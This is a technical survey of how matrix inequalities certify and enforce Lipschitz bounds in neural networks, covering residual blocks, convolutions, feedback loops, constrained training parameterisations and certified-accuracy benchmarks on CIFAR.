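Take a matrix with three blocks of variables and add a corner block E that links the first to the third:

```
[ A    B    E ]
[ Bᵀ   C    D ]
[ Eᵀ   Dᵀ   G ]
```

Eliminating the first block leaves

```
[ C - BᵀA⁻¹B      D - BᵀA⁻¹E ]
[ Dᵀ - EᵀA⁻¹B     G - EᵀA⁻¹E ]
```

If E is zero, only C changes, as in the original recursion. Otherwise the last diagonal block, G, and the link D change too. Even if D was zero, its replacement −BᵀA⁻¹E usually isn't. For example, if A = C = G = 1, B = E = 1/2 and D = 0, the remaining matrix has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. Numerical analysts call such new nonzero blocks fill-in. They arise because the worst-case value of the eliminated variable depends on both remaining variables, so its square contains their product.

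Now consider a chain of n hidden layers with a corner block K_0 between the input and layer n. Eliminating the input links layer 1 to layer n, eliminating layer 1 links layer 2 to layer n, and so on. Only one such link exists at a time, so the cost still grows in proportion to depth. If K_i is the link between layers i and n once everything before layer i is gone, then

K_i = ½ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ K_{i−1}.

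The stage matrices before the last layer follow the same recursion as before, with M_0 now equal to the input's own diagonal block. At each step the last diagonal block loses K_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}⁻¹K_{i−1}. When the elimination reaches layer n − 1, K_{n−1} adds to the link −½W_nᵀΛ_n that is already there. (Because the layers now form a ring, the earlier chordal split into neighbouring pairs doesn't apply. Adding layer n to every pair restores it.)

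### A residual block as one stage

A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network. With one hidden layer it computes

y = u + V·φ(Uu + b) + c.

The crude bound for such a block is 1 + ‖V‖·‖U‖, which assumes that the two paths always reinforce each other. Pauli and colleagues instead treat the whole block as one stage. In the notation used here, with Λ for the multipliers of the hidden layer and X_{i−1} and X_i for the matrices that measure changes before and after the block, they require that

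```
[ X_{i-1} - X_i           -1/2 UᵀΛ - X_i V  ]
[ -1/2 ΛU - VᵀX_i          Λ - VᵀX_i V      ]
```

be positive semidefinite. There is no fill-in, because the ring has only two members, the block's input and its hidden layer, and they are already neighbours.

For fixed multipliers this inequality also gives an explicit recursion. Since Δu = Δy − VΔz, we can write the quadratic form in terms of Δy and Δz and then eliminate Δz. The result is

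M_i = M_{i−1} − Q H⁻¹ Qᵀ,

with Q = M_{i−1}V + ½UᵀΛ and H = Λ + VᵀM_{i−1}V + ½(ΛUV + VᵀUᵀΛ), provided that H is positive definite. This M_i is the largest X_i that the inequality allows when X_{i−1} = M_{i−1}.

The block u − ReLU(u) returns zero for positive inputs and u for negative ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, while the crude bound is 2. With M_{i−1} = 1 and the multiplier 2, Q is zero and M_i = 1, which proves L = 1. For u + ReLU(u), whose paths reinforce each other, the multiplier 1 gives M_i = 1/4 and the exact constant of 2.

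The method can't prove a bound below 1 for any block of this form. The slope condition allows every hidden neuron to be off in both runs, and the block then passes its input on unchanged. For example, a block that computes u − ½ReLU(u) + ½ReLU(−u) halves its input, but the best bound the method can prove for it is still 1.

Keeping the skip connection inside the inequality can give a much tighter Lipschitz bound on trained networks. Pauli and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on MNIST, with eight blocks of 64 neurons between an input and an output layer. Their bound was 13.64, only 2.4% above 13.32, the largest stretch they found by testing inputs. Splitting the network at every block and multiplying the bounds gave 24.37, close to the norm-product bound of 25.97. Most of the improvement over the norm-product bound therefore came from passing a matrix rather than a single number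 from one block to the next.

### Longer skips and a missing cross term

Most residual networks skip over more than one hidden layer. Pauli and colleagues note that their inequality extends to this case but don't work it out. Two papers by another group do, for blocks of the form y = Ax + Bz_n, where z_n is the output of the last of n hidden layers. The squared output change ‖AΔx + BΔz_n‖² contains the product of Δx and Δz_n, which is what creates the corner block. With two hidden layers the matrix is

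```
[ I - F AᵀA        -1/2 W_1ᵀΛ_1     -F AᵀB         ]
[ -1/2 Λ_1W_1       Λ_1             -1/2 W_2ᵀΛ_2   ]
[ -F BᵀA           -1/2 Λ_2W_2       Λ_2 - F BᵀB   ]
```

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, avoided elimination. They used Gershgorin's theorem to require that each diagonal entry outweigh the rest of its row. The resulting limits on the weights are simple but severe. In the rows for the input, for example, all neurons of the first hidden layer must share whatever the skip path leaves over. The paper's rule divides this remainder equally, so with 100 neurons each weight gets a hundredth of it, before scaling by the multipliers. Juston and colleagues concede that their constraints suppress the nonlinear part and leave the network acting much like a linear map.

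Their remedy came in December. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, factorise the matrix into a block triangular matrix, a block diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular one. The diagonal blocks D_1, D_2 and so on are the Schur complements of the elimination, scaled by L², and the fill-in appears in the last row of the triangular factor. For slopes between 0 and 1 and equal multipliers, requiring these blocks to be positive semidefinite leads to three closed-form constraints:

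- ‖A‖ ≤ L, which makes D_1 = L²I − AᵀA semidefinite.
- W_iD_i⁻¹W_iᵀ ≤ 2I for each hidden layer, where D_{i+1} = 2I − W_iD_i⁻¹W_iᵀ for the layers before the last.
- Bᵀ(I + AΣAᵀ)B ≤ 2I − W_nD_n⁻¹W_nᵀ, where Σ collects the effect of the fill-in.

The skip matrix A uses part of the permitted sensitivity, the hidden weights are limited by what remains, and B is limited by what is left after both. The paper then gives formulas that turn arbitrary matrices into weights satisfying these constraints, which the next section discusses.

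The constraint on B is wrong as printed, because it leaves out a cross term. A network with one neuron per layer shows the consequence. Let

z_1 = ReLU(0.866x), z_2 = ReLU(z_1) and y = 0.5x + 0.75z_2,

and test L = 1 with both multipliers equal to 2. The first diagonal block is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and eliminating the input reduces the second from 2 to 1. The link between the two hidden neurons was −1, and the fill-in adds −0.433, so it becomes −1.433. The last block is now 1.25. Eliminating the first hidden neuron subtracts the square of the link and leaves

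1.25 − 1.433² = −0.80,

so these multipliers fail. The paper's formula squares the two parts of the link separately, which gives 1.25 − 1² − 0.433² = 0.06, and the network passes. But for positive x its slope is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.866 = 1.15, so L = 1 is false. With the cross term included, the same multipliers allow an output weight of at most 0.502 instead of 0.75.

The error affects only networks with a skip path. If A is zero, there is no corner block or cross term, and the paper's constraints for plain networks are sound. Juston and colleagues tested both designs on 121 small classification datasets against four other designs with built-in Lipschitz bounds. For certified accuracy at a radius of 72/255, the residual design had an average rank of 2.63 out of six, behind the Sandwich design at 1.93 and ahead of the most similar design, SLL, at 3.41. If the code follows the printed formulas,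 the residual design's certified accuracies are unproven. Computing the exact last block of each trained network would show which networks satisfy the condition anyway.

The paper reports that deep residual versions are numerically unstable without more robust routines for the matrix factorisation. The convolutional version is so computationally demanding that the paper describes training it on CIFAR-10 as prohibitive.

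### Convolutions as small dynamical systems

The full weight matrix of a convolutional layer has a row for every channel at every position of the image, but nearly all its entries are zeros or repeats. Pauli and colleagues use this repetition by treating position as if it were time.

In one dimension, take the layer y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1], which adds each number in a row to the one before it. Moving along the row, we need to remember only the previous number. Call this the state s[i], so that s[i+1] = u[i] and y[i] = u[i] + s[i]. The layer is now a small dynamical system with the same equations at every step. To bound its Lipschitz constant by L, we look for a number p such that at every position

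p·Δs[i]² + L²·Δu[i]² ≥ p·Δs[i+1]² + Δy[i]².

When we add these inequalities over all positions, the terms with p cancel, because each state appears once on each side and the first is zero. What remains is the Lipschitz inequality for the entire row. The condition at a single position is the two by two inequality

```
[ p - 1     -1           ]
[ -1         L² - p - 1  ]
```

≥ 0. With p = 2, the inequality holds for L = 2, and no other p gives a smaller L. The size of the matrix does not depend on the length of the row.

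A convolution over an image needs two kinds of state, one that carries information down the image and one that carries it across. For a kernel of r + 1 by r + 1 weights, the states hold r numbers per output channel and r per input channel. The inequality for a convolution followed by its activation function therefore has r + 1 rows for each input channel and each output channel. A 3 by 3 kernel with 16 input and 16 output channels gives 96 rows. LipSDP would need 6,272 rows for two neighbouring layers with 16 channels each on images of 14 by 14 pixels.

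The approach also covers pooling layers, which replace each small patch of the image by its average or maximum. Averaging over separate patches of 2 by 2 pixels reduces Euclidean length by at least half, and the method accounts for this with a fixed factor. For maximum pooling, it also requires the matrix X_i to be diagonal. The size of the inequality depends on image size again where the network flattens the image into a vector for an ordinary layer, since that layer's inequality has rows for every channel at every position.

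### What shift invariance costs

The small inequality works only if X_i has the same block at every position and no blocks linking different positions. In LipSDP, the matrix left after eliminating earlier layers can link any two pixels and can have different entries at the edge of the image than at its centre. Forcing it to be shift-invariant can therefore loosen the bound.

Treating the image as unbounded causes a related loss. The layer that adds neighbouring numbers has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on arbitrarily long rows, but the exact constant is 1.989 on a row of 14 numbers padded with zeros, and 1.732 on a row of two. The loss is negligible except on very small images, which occur in the deeper layers of many networks. In two dimensions, the inequality is sufficient but not necessary even for unbounded images, and the result depends on how the convolution is written as a dynamical system.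 Earlier work cited by Pauli and colleagues found that using a larger state than necessary can give tighter bounds.

Their experiments show that the restriction measurably loosens the bound. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, they also computed bounds for separate pieces and multiplied them. LipSDP, which treats each convolution as an ordinary layer, gave 15.09. The shift-invariant inequality gave 15.62, even though they had cut the network into fewer pieces for it. But LipSDP ran out of memory on the full network, where the shift-invariant method gave 12.25.

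| Network | Bound | Norm-product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 12.25 | 15.86 | 0.77 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional and 2 ordinary layers | 6.73 | 10.89 | 0.62 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 ordinary layers | 22.24 (split) | 55.24 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, 18-layer convolutional residual network | 101.4 | 343.1 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 82.21 | 109.5 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 ordinary layers | 1,273 (split) | 2,057 | 0.62 |

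The two networks marked "split" needed more than the test laptop's 32 GB of memory. Even in pieces, they took about 4 and 7.5 hours. For the larger one, LipLT, a method that needs no semidefinite program, gave a much better bound of 787, so splitting can loosen the bound by more than the matrix inequality tightens it. The bounds on convolutional networks also leave a wide range of possible values. Testing inputs revealed a stretch of only 15.3 for the convolutional residual network and 31.1 for the larger CIFAR-10 network, and the true constants lie between those values and the certified bounds.

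### Networks in a feedback loop

When a network controls a physical system, engineers want to know whether small disturbances die out or build up. Suppose the state x of a system follows

x_next = ½x − w, with w = ReLU(x).

In the feedback system x_next = 0.5x − w, with the one-neuron ReLU network w = max(0, x), the distance between any two states at least halves at each step, because the right side has slope −1/2 for positive x and 1/2 for negative x. The classical small-gain test uses only the network's Lipschitz constant, which is 1 here, so it must hold for every function with that constant. The test fails because one such function, w = −x, gives x_next = 1.5x, which makes distances grow.

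The full matrix inequality keeps more information. It requires that the squared distance between two states shrink, after subtracting the slope condition with its multiplier λ:

Δx² − (½Δx − Δw)² − λ·Δw·(Δx − Δw) > 0 for all nonzero changes.

The condition holds with λ = 2, which proves convergence. The product ΔxΔw from the middle term links the network's input to its output, so the method can account for the direction of the network's effect. With several layers between x and w, this product becomes a corner block. A residual block has the same structure, since y = Ax + Bz_n is one step of a feedback loop.

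*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* handles the general case, where the loop may contain uncertain parts besides the network, such as actuators that don't deliver exactly the commanded force. The goal is to bound the incremental gain, which is the largest ratio of the change in the loop's output to the change in the disturbance, both measured over the whole run. The method splits the full inequality into one that involves only the physical system and an unknown symmetric matrix Y, and another that involves only the network and Y. The matrix Y has a block Y_1 for the network's input, a block Y_2 for its output and an off-diagonal block Y_3 between them. Choosing Y_1 = −I, Y_2 = F·I and Y_3 = 0 turns the network's inequality into LipSDP and recovers the small-gain test.

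To remove the network's depth from the problem, fix Y_1 and the multipliers of all layers except the last. Elimination then starts from M_0 = −Y_1. The corner block is still unknown, but it spreads linearly, so we can compute how it spreads before choosing it. After eliminating everything before layer i, the link between layers i and n is −Γ_iY_3, where

Γ_0 = I and Γ_i = ½ · Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ Γ_{i−1}.

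In the second recursion, when there is no corner block, Γ_iᵀΔz_i is the worst-case input change for a given Δz_i, meaning the one that makes the quadratic form smallest. The first recursion gives only the value of the form in that worst case, but analyzing a system that feeds its output back to its input also requires the input change itself.

Let S be the sum of Γ_iᵀM_i⁻¹Γ_i over i from 0 to n − 2. The condition on the network becomes that

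```
[ M_{n-1}                          -1/2 W_nᵀΛ_n - Γ_{n-1}Y_3     0    ]
[ -1/2 Λ_nW_n - Y_3ᵀΓ_{n-1}ᵀ        Λ_n - Y_2                   -Y_3ᵀ ]
[ 0                                -Y_3                          S⁻¹  ]
```

be positive definite. The third row and column use the Schur complement in reverse, so that all remaining unknowns enter linearly. The size of the matrix depends on the widths of the last two layers and the dimensions of the loop, but not on the number of layers.

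The reduced test is sufficient but not necessary, because it fixes Y_1 and the earlier multipliers, and the test might succeed with other choices. The elimination is exact for the chosen values, so the reduction is conservative only because those values are fixed.

Any of the fast Lipschitz methods can supply the earlier multipliers. If Y_1 is not −I, we factorise −Y_1 as RᵀR, replace W_1 with W_1R⁻¹, and run the method as usual.

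The experiments used the docking spacecraft and two artificial systems, with one and five state variables, from the earlier comparison of Lipschitz methods. The spacecraft's network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each thruster's force could be off by up to 5%. The table gives the certified gains.

| Method | One state, 20 layers | One state, 5,000 layers | Five states, 20 layers | Five states, 5,000 layers | Docking |
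|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inequality | 6.48 | out of memory | 7.76 | out of memory | 1.15 |
| Reduced, EP-LipSDP | 6.51 | out of memory | 7.91 | out of memory | 1.23 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | out of memory | 9.82 | out of memory | 1.79 |
| Reduced, ECLipsE-GC | 7.75 | 6.92 | 8.85 | 7.72 | 1.46 |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 7.61 | 10.74 | 10.29 | 2.08 |

With good multipliers, the reduced test comes within 2% of the full inequality on the two artificial systems at 20 layers and within 7% on the docking example. At 5,000 layers, where the full inequality can't be solved for comparison, its result is 9% lower than the small-gain test's for one system and 25% lower for the other. The paper reports running times similar to those of the small-gain test, although these exclude the search for the smallest gain.

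The reduction helps much less with width. In the docking network, the last two layers have 256 and 2 neurons, so the reduced matrix still covers about half of the network's neurons.

The theorem guarantees that, without disturbances, any two runs of the loop approach each other, but it does not guarantee that they settle at a fixed point, as engineers may want. The paper constructs a loop with a time-varying uncertain part that satisfies the full inequality but never settles. If one run converges, all the others converge to the same point.

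### Input and output sets

Some verification questions concern a set of inputs instead of pairs, such as whether every input in a given box or ball leads to an output below some limit. The quadratic form then describes a single run of the network, and the stacked vector contains the constant 1 alongside the input and the layers. Biases and the limits on inputs and outputs multiply this constant, so the matrix gets an extra row and column that border the other blocks and generally have nonzero entries for every layer.

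Take z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. To prove z ≤ 1, subtract the known facts 1 − x² ≥ 0 and z(x − z) ≥ 0, with multipliers 1/2 and 1, from the wanted expression 1 − z. The remainder is

½(x − z)² + ½(z − 1)²,

which is never negative. For the vector (1, x, z) its matrix is

```
[  1/2    0     -1/2 ]
[  0      1/2   -1/2 ]
[ -1/2   -1/2    1   ]
```

The entry between 1 and x is zero only because the interval is centred at zero.

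We can eliminate the layers as before if we leave the constant until last. Each step changes the border blocks that couple the constant to the remaining layers, but it creates no new blocks because the border may already be nonzero everywhere. Each step also carries one extra vector, which adds little computation compared with the stage matrix. Eliminating the last layer leaves a single number, and the proof succeeds if that number is nonnegative.

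Including the constant can recover information that the Lipschitz condition loses. Network B computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, but its best provable Lipschitz bound is 2. For inputs between −1 and 1, that bound only guarantees an output between −2 and 2. By the proof above, the first neuron's output is at most 1. The second neuron's output is never negative, so the network's output is at most 1, and by symmetry it is at least −1, which gives the exact range.

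## Training networks that satisfy the conditions by construction

Ordinary training often produces a network whose Lipschitz constant L is so large that even a tight bound on it certifies very little. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of L can't help much, because only training can move the decision boundary away from the data. The alternative is to set an upper bound on L first and restrict training to weights that provably satisfy it.

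### Why training is harder than checking

When we check a finished network, the weights are fixed numbers, so the joint matrix is affine in the multipliers. During training the weights are unknown too, so a block such as −½Λ_1W_1 is a product of two unknowns. The joint condition is then no longer an LMI, and the weights that satisfy it don't form a convex set.

The set of weights that satisfy the joint condition is not convex. For the network y = w_2·ReLU(w_1·x) with Lipschitz bound L = 1, the condition allows exactly the weights with |w_1·w_2| ≤ 1. It allows (w_1, w_2) = (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2), but not their average (1.25, 1.25), whose product is about 1.56.

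One remedy is to fix the multipliers. The only nonlinear term left is then F·W_lᵀW_l, and applying the Schur complement in reverse makes it linear. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) describes another remedy, a change of variables that treats V_i = Λ_iW_i as the unknown and recovers W_i = Λ_i⁻¹V_i afterwards. In the example, one network has λ = 1/2 and v = 1, and the other has λ = 8 and v = 4. Averaging λ, v and w_2 across the two networks gives λ = 4.25, v = 2.5 and w_2 = 1.25. Then w_1 = v/λ = 0.588, and the product w_1w_2 is 0.735, which is acceptable.

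The new variables make the constraint convex, but the training problem is still nonconvex because the loss is. Every training step must also keep a matrix semidefinite, and this matrix has a row for each neuron. Wang and Manchester report that this requirement becomes a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

### Alternating between training and enforcing

Pauli, Koch and colleagues took the first route in 2020. They keep two copies of the weights and repeat three steps:

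1. Update the first copy by gradient descent, reducing both the training loss and the distance to the second copy.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for a second copy that stays close to the first and satisfies the matrix inequality with fixed multipliers.
3. Adjust the penalty on the remaining difference between the copies.

In one version L is prescribed, and in the other reducing L is part of the objective. With a prescribed L, the second copy satisfies the bound after every round. The first copy is guaranteed to satisfy it only if the two copies agree, which has not been proven to happen. The second copy is therefore the one to deploy, and its accuracy has to be measured separately. Fixing the multipliers, for example at values found by running LipSDP on a previously trained network, also excludes any weights whose bound could be certified only with different multipliers.

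On MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, ordinary training gave 96.65% accuracy and a Lipschitz bound of 96.6. The version that makes L small gave 96.45% accuracy and a bound of 8.74, but took 43 minutes to train instead of one. A standard penalty on weight size reached a similar bound, 9.49, but only 90.58% accuracy. Pauli and colleagues tested the result with random noise, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certified radius for each image.

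The training method in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still alternates between gradient steps and a semidefinite program. It moves the products of unknowns into a separate nonconvex equation, so global convergence remains unproved. Large networks may also need further approximation or decomposition, according to the paper.

### A formula for one layer

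Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid the solver by satisfying a small inequality with a formula, one layer at a time. Their main layer is a residual block,

h(x) = x − 2·W T⁻¹ φ(Wᵀx + b),

where each column of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron and T is a positive diagonal matrix. The block is 1-Lipschitz whenever WᵀW ≤ T.

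To prove this, write Δv = WᵀΔx and expand the square:

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4·ΔvᵀT⁻¹Δz + 4·ΔzᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹Δz.

Since WᵀW ≤ T, the last term is at most 4·ΔzᵀT⁻¹Δz. Hence

‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4·ΔzᵀT⁻¹(Δv − Δz) ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

where the second step is the slope condition with multipliers 4T⁻¹. The factor −2WT⁻¹ follows from the residual inequality in the previous section. The skip path already passes the input on at full length, so the top left block is zero. The block beside it must then be zero too, and this determines the output weights.

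The same condition makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz. Several earlier designs turn out to be different choices of T:

- T = ‖W‖²·I divides the weights by their largest singular value, a method known as spectral normalisation.
- T = I with WᵀW = I gives orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every input change.
- T_jj = Σ_k |G_jk|, with G = WᵀW, gives the almost-orthogonal layer, or AOL.

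Araujo and colleagues generalise the last choice to

T_jj = Σ_k |G_jk| · q_k/q_j,

where the positive numbers q_j are learned along with the weights. They derive it from Gershgorin's theorem, but there is also a direct proof. For any vector v,

vᵀGv ≤ Σ |G_jk|·|v_j|·|v_k| ≤ ½ · Σ |G_jk| · (v_j²·q_k/q_j + v_k²·q_j/q_k) = vᵀTv,

with the sums running over all j and k. The second step is the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². If G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), equal values of q give T the entries 2 and 3. Setting q_2/q_1 = 1.618 makes both entries 2.618, which is ‖W‖², so the formula includes spectral normalisation for this matrix. Araujo and colleagues call the resulting residual block an SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL.

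A guarantee by construction holds only if the code computes the formula exactly. To avoid dividing by zero, the original SLL code added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator q_j but not to the numerator. For a single neuron with weight 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, this gives T = 1/2 instead of 1. The layer then computes x − 4·ReLU(x), which has slope −3 for positive x, although the certificate is based on a Lipschitz constant of 1. Kai Hu reported the mistake. In the corrected results for the largest CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy stayed at 73.3%.

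### What a limit on every layer costs

A network is 1-Lipschitz if all its layers are, but this condition is not necessary. For example, Network A computes |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz, using two weight matrices of norm √2. Scaling both matrices to norm 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves the margins. The proved L stays at 1, so every certified radius is also halved.

A ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and one output can't represent |x| if both weight matrices have norm at most 1, however many neurons it has. Each neuron, when active, adds the product of its two weights to the slope. Far to the right, only neurons with positive incoming weights contribute to the slope, and far to the left, only those with negative incoming weights do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of all these products sum to at most 1, but slopes of 1 and −1 would require a sum of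 at least 2.

The loss comes from combining ReLU with plain linear layers. A residual SLL block with W = T = 1 computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. Designers can also replace ReLU with an activation that preserves the length of gradients, such as MaxMin or the absolute value.

### Building the joint condition into the weights

Wang and Manchester constrain the network as a whole and still train it with ordinary gradient descent. They use the fact that any matrix of the form PPᵀ is positive semidefinite. If we choose P freely and read the weights off PPᵀ, the joint condition holds automatically. However, PPᵀ must also be zero in every block that links non-neighbouring layers, and its multiplier blocks must be diagonal.

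In the notation used here, write Λ_i = Ψ_i² with Ψ_i diagonal and positive, and use the Schur complement in reverse to give the output its own block. After dividing the rows and columns of each hidden layer by Ψ_i, the matrix for two hidden layers is

```
[  I     -C_1ᵀ    0      0    ]
[ -C_1    I      -C_2ᵀ   0    ]
[  0     -C_2     I     -C_3ᵀ ]
[  0      0      -C_3    I    ]
```

with C_1 = ½Ψ_1W_1, C_2 = ½Ψ_2W_2Ψ_1⁻¹ and C_3 = W_3Ψ_2⁻¹/L. Now take

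```
P = [  I     0     0     0   ]
    [ -B_1   A_1   0     0   ]
    [  0    -B_2   A_2   0   ]
    [  0     0    -B_3   A_3 ]
```

Multiplying out PPᵀ gives the right pattern if A_iA_iᵀ + B_iB_iᵀ = I for every layer. The weights are then

W_1 = 2·Ψ_1⁻¹B_1,

W_i = 2·Ψ_i⁻¹ B_i A_{i−1}ᵀ Ψ_{i−1} for the other hidden layers,

W_l = L · B_l A_{l−1}ᵀ Ψ_{l−1}.

Substituting these weights into the layer-by-layer recursion gives M_i = Ψ_iA_iA_iᵀΨ_i, so A_i is a square root of the stage matrix M_i, up to scaling. We run the recursion in reverse, choosing the square root first and deriving the weights from it, instead of computing M_i from the weights and checking whether it is positive.

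The remaining constraint, A_iA_iᵀ + B_iB_iᵀ = I, is the job of the Cayley transform. For any matrices X and Y of suitable size, let

Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2·Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the symmetric part of I + Z is I + YᵀY, which is positive definite. The constraint follows from Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY. With a single neuron and a single input, Y is a number t, and the formulas become A = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and B = −2t/(1 + t²). As t varies, the point (A, B) moves around the unit circle.

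For y = w_2·ReLU(w_1·x), the weights are w_1 = 2B_1/ψ and w_2 = L·B_2·A_1·ψ. Their product is L·B_2·(2A_1B_1). Since |B_2| and |2A_1B_1| are at most 1, |w_1·w_2| is at most L. The scale ψ cancels in the product, so training can make either weight as large as needed.

We can also write the network in the coordinates h_i = A_iᵀΨ_iz_i, starting from h_0 = x:

h_i = A_iᵀΨ_i φ(2·Ψ_i⁻¹B_i h_{i−1} + b_i).

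Wang and Manchester call this a sandwich layer because the activation sits between two matrices. Every layer is 1-Lipschitz in these coordinates, since ‖Δh_i‖² equals Δz_iᵀM_iΔz_i, which cannot increase from layer to layer. Limiting each layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore loses nothing if distance at layer i is measured with M_i. The loss in the previous example came from using plain Euclidean distance at every layer.

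Wang and Manchester showed the difference by training networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters to fit a square wave. A network fits the wave's jumps best when it uses all of the allowed slope. The table gives the largest stretch they found by searching, as a percentage of the prescribed L.

| Prescribed L | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
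| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

At L = 1, the individual AOL and orthogonal layers came within 1% of their limit, but the networks built from them reached only about three quarters of the permitted slope. The sandwich network had a norm-product bound of 65.9, although its certified bound was 1.

### Which networks the parameterisation covers

Wang and Manchester claim that their parameterisation is complete, meaning that it can produce every network that satisfies the joint condition and no others. It cannot produce any others because PPᵀ is always semidefinite, but showing that it can produce every such network takes more care.

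Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with eigenvalue −1. In the example with one neuron, no finite t gives A = −1. This limitation doesn't matter, because multiplying both A_i and B_{i+1} on the right by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the weights unchanged, and we can always choose that matrix to make A_i positive semidefinite.

Singular stage matrices are covered too. Network A with L = 1 needs Λ_1 = 2I, which makes M_1 singular and defeats the strict condition. The parameterisation still produces it, with every entry of A_1 equal to 1/2. (For A_{i−1} = 0, the printed proof resets this matrix to I, which would violate the constraint. No reset is necessary, since W_i is then zero and B_i = 0 produces it.)

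The parameterisation does not quite cover every network that satisfies the joint condition, because the condition here allows zero multipliers. For example, let W_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and W_2 = (1, 0), so that the second neuron has no effect on the output. At L = 1 the multipliers must be 2 and 0, but Ψ_i is always positive, so the parameterisation excludes this network. It covers the network at every larger L. Wang and Manchester's theorem assumes positive multipliers, so it is correct as stated.

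"Complete" refers only to networks whose bound the joint condition can prove. Network B has Lipschitz constant 1, but the best bound the condition can prove for it is 2, so training at L = 1 cannot produce its weights. No ReLU network with one hidden layer that satisfies the joint condition at L = 1 can compute x on the whole line. Its slope would have to be 1 at both ends, and replacing every ReLU with the identity would add the two slopes to give 2, which the condition does not allow. On a limited range, a network can compute x by using a bias, because ReLU(x + c) − c equals x for all x above −c.

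### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | The bound holds for | Networks excluded | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | The constrained copy, after every round | Those that need other multipliers | A semidefinite program per round |
| One-layer formulas | Every parameter value | Those with a layer that expands distances | A norm, sum or orthogonalisation per layer |
| Sandwich layers | Every parameter value | Those whose bound the joint condition can't prove | A matrix inverse per layer |

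The last two methods always satisfy the condition in exact arithmetic, even before training starts. But they don't guarantee accuracy, since a network whose weights are all zero satisfies every Lipschitz bound and gives every image the same scores. A poor fit isn't evidence that L is too small, because gradient descent may have missed a better network within the constraint.

For convolutions, Wang and Manchester apply the Cayley transform to many small matrices in the frequency domain. *LipKernel* (2024) uses the transform with the state-space description of convolutions from the previous section.

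### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Most papers use the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the smallest is equivalent to changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by about two thirds of a brightness step, and the largest to changing them by just under two steps.

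The strongest recent results come from *LipNeXt*, which also reports figures for BRONet, a 2025 network with orthogonal layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with the corrected 2023 result for comparison. "Extra data" means training also used images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
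| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt network has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. The paper attributes this decline to overfitting on a small dataset, and training with the generated images largely removes it. Without those images, both networks certify fewer images than the 2023 network at radius 108/255.

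None of these networks uses the joint condition. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and applies the absolute value to some of its channels. Both operations preserve the length of gradients, so a matrix inequality could tighten the norm-product bound only slightly. The updates require little computation. Each one multiplies a weight matrix by an approximately orthogonal matrix close to I, and the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data.

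Constraining the whole network does help when the rest of the design is similar. Wang and Manchester compared networks on CIFAR-100 with 48 million parameters and a prescribed L of 2. Sandwich layers reached 57.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% under attacks of size 36/255, while orthogonal layers reached 52.2% and 42.5%. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy, not certificates. Juston and colleagues compared methods on 121 small datasets, where sandwich layers also ranked first for clean accuracy, with an average rank of 2.02 out of six, against 3.42 for orthogonal layers.

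On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached 46.3% clean accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 in 2023. LipNeXt reached 57.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy, but it had ten times as many parameters and a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers.

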